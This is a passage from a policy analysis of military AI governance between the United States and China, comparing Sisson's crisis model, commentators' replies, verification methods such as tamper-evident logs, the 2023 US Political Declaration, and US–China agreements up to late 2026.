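Sisson's category of unidentifiable errors does little to help engineers. Sun proposes that armed forces keep detailed logs of AI failures, sorted by nature and effect, and write regular reports on cases where a system's decisions differ sharply from what its operators expected. An example would be a missile-defence system that fails to recognise an incoming threat. With enough cases, engineers could begin to distinguish failures caused by the model's own limitations from those with outside causes. Sun does not say whether governments would share these logs with each other. Shared logs would be more convincing than a description of test procedures, but they would also reveal the systems' weaknesses.

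Sun uses a common distinction between three levels of human control. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it, and one with a human out of the loop acts without human approval or intervention. He would allow only the first two for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. He would let some surveillance and logistics systems gradually move to the third if people can trace afterwards what the systems did.

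It makes sense to require less human control over a supply truck than over a missile, but Sun's proposal should be stricter in two places. A nuclear system with a human only on the loop could act because an officer was too slow to object, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that humans make the decision. Surveillance is also hard to separate from targeting, as in the ferry example, where a commander used a surveillance system's label to choose a target.

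Sun also warns that many systems keep a human in or on the loop in name only, to give formal approval with little real opportunity to intervene. He wants governments to be able to demonstrate that human control is genuine. The American campaign against Iran in 2026 illustrates the problem. AI generated about 1,000 targets for the first day, and one officer checking them all without a break would have had less than 90 seconds for each. A larger staff would have had longer, but the military used the system for its speed.

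On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, report that Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. They cite a *Military Times* investigation that found the likely cause was old data in the Maven targeting system, which still listed the school as a military compound. They say people were involved in the decision but deferred to the software. If so, the strike could have complied with a rule requiring human authorisation.

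A person who authorises a weapon has genuine control only if they can refuse to do so. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, called it a false alarm instead of following procedure. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Kahl's rule would do more if it also guaranteed whoever authorises a weapon enough time and information to make such a judgement.

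Sun proposes a hybrid answer to Sisson's question about priorities, in which governments would start with systems that are close to use and keep monitoring immature ones in case one advances suddenly. He also wants governments to agree on red lines, or military uses of AI that are strictly off limits, though he does not list any. To help restrain an arms race, he proposes advance notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. Notice of deployments would be a much bigger concession than the notice of exercises Kahl proposes. A navy loses little by announcing a drill, but announcing where it is sending autonomous submarines would defeat much of the purpose of having them.

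### Whether trust has to come first

Xiao bases her reply on the security dilemma, which the American political scientist John Herz described in 1950. No authority stands above states to protect them, and none can be sure what the others intend, so each arms for its own safety. The others see the weapons, feel less safe and arm in turn. If the United States used AI to track Chinese submarines because it feared a surprise attack, China might build more missiles in case it lost the submarines, and the United States would then have more to fear.

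Xiao sees many features of this dilemma in US–China competition in AI. She attributes much of the problem to American export controls and talk of winning a race, which Beijing reads as containment, though she acknowledges that China's rise and industrial programmes alarmed Washington earlier. She concludes that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward".

Taken literally, that would put Kahl's list on hold. But the steps Xiao recommends are modest and could begin without much trust. She wants the two countries to keep official channels open during crises and to exchange AI safety principles and best practices. Unlike Sun, she uses "red lines" to mean subjects too sensitive for cooperation. She wants both sides to mark these out and not keep expanding them. She calls Sisson's ranking exercise a constructive starting point because working on it would reduce misunderstandings,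 which means the talks themselves would build some of the trust.

The history of arms control inspections gives her stricter claim some support. Wan and colleagues studied 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. They infer that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. But they also observe that the most durable inspection regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating, so fear may have mattered more than trust.

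More limited agreements have fewer requirements. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported for the Associated Press that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Two months later, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay in the loop on major military AI decisions, but neither side explained how that would work. At the same time, Washington tightened a ban on Chinese companies.

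Distrust did not prevent modest agreements, though it may help explain why they are vague. The agreements could build trust later, but only if the two countries use them. If a drone ship sinks a fishing boat and nobody responds on the new communication channel, the countries will probably trust each other less than if they had never set it up.

In her closing comment, Sisson accepts that her model goes into neither the technical detail nor the politics. She calls it deductive, meaning that it starts from general concepts and works towards cases, so that people discuss the choices and values involved instead of trading stories about incidents. Its purpose is "not to prove or to predict" but to be useful to people in both countries who are preparing for a time when politics allows more.

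By that standard the model has had some success. Kahl repeats her four government uses word for word in his definitions and applies her three criteria in his list of incidents. But he could have proposed notice of drone exercises and human authorisation of weapons without the model, and he used none of her methods to prioritise his eight measures.

### The case against AI arms control, and what verification can do

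Some American analysts think Washington should not seek such agreements at all. Two of them are Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, and they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record during the Cold War. They expect that American courts and agencies would make American firms obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese firms did not. They also argue that China gains from anything that slows the leader, because it is behind in advanced models and chips.

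Dodge and Hochberg add that nobody could detect cheating, because the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. A footnote discloses that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section in which they make this argument. They propose that the United States and its allies instead deny China the inputs, above all advanced chips and the machines that make them.

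This objection is serious for a treaty that caps AI capabilities, which Kahl did not propose. China would gain little by failing to announce a drone exercise, and the United States would lose little by announcing its own. The objection is stronger against his limits on use, because Chinese drones could fire first if American drones had to wait for human approval and Chinese ones secretly did not. CNAS concedes that China has a poor record on past commitments, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but argues that Washington already has its own policy on military AI and can promote responsible behaviour without constraining its capabilities. To the extent that American forces already require human approval, a mutual pledge would constrain them little further, even if China broke it.

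The preferred alternative also has a detection problem. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe an alleged scheme to divert servers containing restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore, and they report that Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. They conclude that enforcement must be much stricter.

They are too sweeping about verifying AI in general, but closer to the truth about weapons. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One reason is that modern cryptography can show that a computation followed a rule without revealing the data, a technique suggested in Lawfare for a US–China treaty. But Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today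 and only "limited" after five years of serious work, because nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it.

The experts examine four ways a government could show that its weapons comply with limits on AI. It could show that the AI has no physical access to the trigger, or that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy. It could prove that the weapon carries an approved model, which would require hardware that does not yet exist. Or it could keep logs and open them for inspection later.

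The logs are best suited to Kahl's rule on human authorisation. A drone would record what its sensors detected, what the software recommended and when a person approved the shot. It would then compute a short digital fingerprint of the record and send only that to the other side. The fingerprint does not reveal the record's contents, but it will no longer match if anyone alters the record afterwards. A neutral body could open the record months or years later and check it. The recorded times would also show whether the officer had minutes or only seconds to decide, which bears on Sun's worry about nominal control.

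This scheme needs no speculative technology, according to Harack and colleagues, but a government could feed false data into the log before the drone computes the fingerprint. Human inspectors would also learn details of the government's operations that are unrelated to the rule. A check made years later may deter misuse, but it cannot calm a crisis while it is happening.

Even with better technology, each government will have to decide how much doubt to accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every inspection was also a chance to spy, and neither government derived its number from the science. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they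 signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have required inspectors.

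## The US Political Declaration and official US–China commitments compared with Sisson's proposals

The United States has also promoted rules for military AI that each state applies to its own forces, so they need no inspectors. The State Department published them on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised. The department issued a revised two-page text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, that November.

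The Declaration is not a treaty. In their paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that the Declaration neither changes nor adds to states' legal duties. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the Declaration, and the commentary is partly meant to promote it.

### The ten measures

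Most of the ten measures concern how armed forces build and check their AI systems. Armed forces should give each system an explicit, well-defined use and test it for that use throughout its service life. If a system keeps learning, they should monitor it in case it loses a safety feature. Auditors from the state's own defence establishment should be able to examine a system's data sources and design. People who use a system or approve its use need enough training to know its limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Armed forces should also reduce unintended bias and have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

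The other measures concern responsibility. Armed forces should adopt the principles, personnel should take appropriate care, and governments should use legal reviews or similar steps to keep military AI within international law. Senior officials should oversee systems whose use could have serious consequences.

The Declaration covers far more than weapons. Steene and Jenks include intelligence systems, software that advises commanders, and even payroll. The Declaration would therefore cover the surveillance program in the earlier example that mistook a ferry for a warship.

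Some of the measures are narrower than they appear. Steene and Jenks explain that the transparency measure does not entitle anyone outside a state's own defence establishment to see anything. They also point out that the measure on oversight by senior officials covers the development and deployment of AI, but not its use. A senior Pentagon official might have to approve a new jamming drone, for example, but not the decision to jam a particular Chinese ship. Six of the ten measures use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks take this to mean that precautions should increase with the harm a failure could do, which is sensible, but each government decides for itself what is enough.

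Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they apply the measures and to keep discussing them with each other. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, calls the Declaration the most comprehensive multilateral confidence-building measure for military AI. It is the most comprehensive in scope, but it does little to help states understand each other's conduct. A Chinese officer can learn from it that the United States intends to test its systems, but not what the tests found.

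### What changed in November 2023

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists all twelve points of the first version of the Declaration. In the revision, the State Department moved the point on continued discussions into a separate list of commitments and removed the one on nuclear weapons, under which states would have kept humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

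Neither Kahn nor Steene and Jenks explain why the clause disappeared. Kahn wanted the nuclear powers to replace it with a separate commitment. She thought this could be "an easy win", because the United States, Britain and France already followed the principle in practice.

The State Department made several smaller changes too:

- Personnel no longer have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", only appropriate care.
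- Armed forces no longer have to publish their principles, although endorsing states still promise to release some information.
- The reference to exports of military AI is gone.
- The ability to switch off a misbehaving system was a design requirement and is now an example of a safeguard.
- The warning about automation bias is new, as is a suggestion that states consider using AI to protect civilians.

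Apart from the additions, the new text is less demanding, which may have made it easier to endorse. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), in the *American Journal of International Law*, reports that Washington had announced no endorsing states when the article went to press that autumn. On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced more than thirty. Months of diplomacy could also explain the increase.

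### The Declaration and the seven sources of crisis

Sisson does not mention the Declaration in the Brookings paper and appears not to have commented on it elsewhere, so this comparison is not hers. The table compares the Declaration's measures with the seven sources of crisis in her model.

| Source of crisis | Measures that bear on it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable error in the AI model | Testing, defined uses, audits, bias reduction, training | Other states do not see the test results |
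| Unidentifiable error in the AI model | Monitoring, deactivation | Operators must notice the fault in time |
| Unintentional signal distortion | Testing, training, safeguards | Engineers may not test for a rare event such as a severe solar storm |
| Accidental or unauthorised disruption | Training, care, senior oversight, deactivation | No duty to tell the state affected |
| Accidental or unauthorised destruction | Training, care, senior oversight, deactivation | Deactivation comes too late once a weapon has hit |
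| Intentional disruption | Legal review | An act can be lawful and still cause a crisis |
| Intentional destruction | Legal review | An act can be lawful and still cause a crisis |

The Declaration's measures on testing and deactivation deal almost entirely with technical failures and accidents. If a navy deliberately floods a rival's radar with false targets and the software works as designed, there is no unintended behaviour to stop. Testing may even help the attack succeed, because the Declaration calls for tests of effectiveness as well as safety.

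For deliberate acts, the Declaration relies on existing law. This offers some protection, since an AI-guided cyberattack meant to shut down civilian hospitals in wartime would break the law of armed conflict. But a rival's radar or command network can be a lawful target in war. An attack on a network that carries both conventional and nuclear orders could pass legal review, and the other side might then fear for its nuclear forces. The ban on attacking nuclear command systems that Sisson proposed in 2021 addresses this danger directly, as does Kahl's narrower pledge.

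The Declaration also offers little help once a crisis has begun. Operators may switch off a faulty drone, but their government has no duty to tell its rival what happened, and the Declaration contains none of the rules for responses that Sisson wants governments to consider.

General-purpose AI models make the Declaration's measure on defined uses harder to follow. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the US Department of War reached agreements in May 2026 to deploy the technology of eight leading AI companies on its classified networks. An officer could use the same language model to summarise a report and to rank targets. To follow the Declaration, the armed forces would have to define and test each use separately, and test again when a new model arrived. The department's rule that forces must adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release leaves little time for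 this.

The strike on the school in Minab shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge compliance with the Declaration. If old targeting data and people's deference to software caused the strike, the Declaration's provisions on audits and automation bias already addressed both. The United States wrote the Declaration, but no other government can check whether American forces followed it before the strike.

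### A code for each state and a process for two rivals

A code that each state applies to itself works without the rival's consent, which is a great advantage. If American engineers find the gap in the ferry data, the ferry does not sink, whatever China does with its own software. The objection that China would cheat has much less force than it would against a treaty, because American forces lose nothing by testing their software well even if Chinese forces test theirs badly.

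Such a code can also cover many countries. Japan has endorsed the US Political Declaration, and if a faulty Japanese drone hit a Chinese ship, the United States could be drawn in as Japan's ally. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on their own systems would not make that drone safer.

Other protections require both the United States and China to take part. Improving its own procedures won't let the United States ensure that Beijing answers a call or gives notice of a Chinese drone exercise. Kahn points to the Cold War examples of the Washington–Moscow hotline, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 and advance notice of large military manoeuvres under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Each addressed a narrow part of the danger that one side would misread the other, and Kahn argues that they worked because they reinforced each other. She sees the Declaration as a first step that needs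 similar additions.

Sisson wants the United States and China to rank the dangers of military AI together, but the Declaration does not rank them. The same ten measures apply to payroll software and missiles alike, and each government decides how strictly to apply them.

The Declaration's measure on testing resembles the testing recommendation in the 2022 brief that Sisson co-wrote, which came out a few months before the Declaration. The resemblance is weak evidence that the brief influenced the Declaration, because both could draw on older Pentagon policy. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, including reliability, and Steene and Jenks trace the Declaration's measure on bias to another of the five.

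### Endorsements, summits and the UN

Support grew quickly at first. Wang reported for the *South China Morning Post* in November 2023 that 45 countries had joined, with China "notably absent". By the endorsing states' first full meeting in March 2024, 54 had joined, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At the meeting, the states planned three working groups.

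At the Hague summit in 2023, China had joined the United States and 55 other governments in a less specific call to action, which invited states to develop their own national strategies and principles for military AI. This brought China into the wider discussion without committing it to the American list of measures.

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons thought the Declaration much too weak. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". A UN group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2016, but it can act only by consensus. By 2023 a clear majority of states wanted a binding agreement, while the United States opposed one and preferred statements on how existing law applies. That July the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026.

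Even a successful treaty on such weapons would cover only part of Sisson's subject. It might prevent a drone from choosing its own target, but it would not necessarily deal with a surveillance error that misleads a human commander, or with AI-assisted jamming. Kahn similarly says the UN talks address a fraction of the military uses of AI.

The UN still has an advantage in legitimacy. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report for the UN's disarmament research institute, summarises consultations held in 2025 with states from five regions. Many of these states preferred to negotiate at the UN rather than through outside initiatives. In her reply to Sisson, Xiao also recommends working through the UN, although she writes as a scholar and not for the Chinese government.

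In February 2026, the United States and China did not endorse a new non-binding declaration at the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain. Pandey's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed it. Some attendees blamed tensions between the United States and its European allies for other countries' hesitation, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

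Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* presents the views of an analyst named Jin, who argues that China distrusted vague phrases such as "responsible use" and feared that the framework would lock in a Western lead. Jin also argues that the United States wanted to avoid constraints on transparency and keep its freedom to act in the grey zone between peace and war. These are one analyst's explanations, and the two governments may not share them.

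It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports the 2023 Declaration. The United States refused to sign a different text in Spain, but that did not withdraw it from the Declaration. In June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that places responsibility for the use of AI within the military and intelligence chains of command. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees considerable continuity between the memorandum and the Biden administration's rules on accountability. The administration may therefore keep some of the Declaration's practices even if it has little interest in recruiting more states.

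### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no joint commitment. Presidents Biden and Xi made the first joint commitment when they met in Lima that November, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Biden–Xi statement partly filled the gap left by the clause deleted from the Declaration. That clause had covered actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself. The statement would allow an AI system to detect an attack and make the kind of judgement Petrov made in 1983, as long as a human leader then decided whether to launch. A leader with only minutes to decide and no independent information might simply accept the system's assessment.

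The statement nevertheless secured China's acceptance of a specific principle about military AI, which the Declaration had not. In her reply to Sisson, Xiao calls the statement a valuable precedent because it showed that security rivals can still agree on matters of survival.

Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had agreed on this principle earlier, which may have helped if officials took up their work, as Edelman says they can. But officials could also have found the idea elsewhere. The first version of the Declaration included it in February 2023, and Kahn publicly urged the nuclear powers to commit to it in January 2024. The unofficial talks may have mattered most by showing Washington that Chinese experts could accept the principle.

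Official contacts resumed in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI, and the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). They also proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky reports in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

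During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to both the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except for one term. The Chinese text has "AI" where the American one has "Super Intelligence (SI)", because Trump dislikes the usual name and has proposed replacing it with this one. A reader who took the American term literally might think the channel covered only machines far more capable than people, and not an ordinary drone with a software fault. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries are meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

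In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel was still being built. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. The governments had scheduled their next exchange on AI for that month.

An accident with an AI-enabled warship could fall under both the incident channel and the planned memorandum on military crisis communications. China's Foreign Ministry gave few details about the memorandum, according to Wu. Unless the governments decide in advance which office should call, two offices might each wait for the other or send different accounts of the accident.

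In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in the loop on major military AI decisions. Their agreement is broader than the Biden–Xi statement, which covers only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Both governments would probably regard an order to sink a warship as a major decision, but they might disagree about an order to jam its radar. The agreement also does not specify how much time or information the human must have.

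No public evidence shows that either government has officially adopted any of Sisson's ideas. The incident channel fits her category of preparedness and resembles proposals by Kahl and Qi, but hotlines between rivals are much older than any of this work. The two governments also chose their measures without announcing a shared method for ranking dangers, which Sisson wanted as the first step. They may still need something similar, because the September statements do not define an "incident" and the officials who run the channel will have to decide which failures and uses of AI are serious enough for a call.
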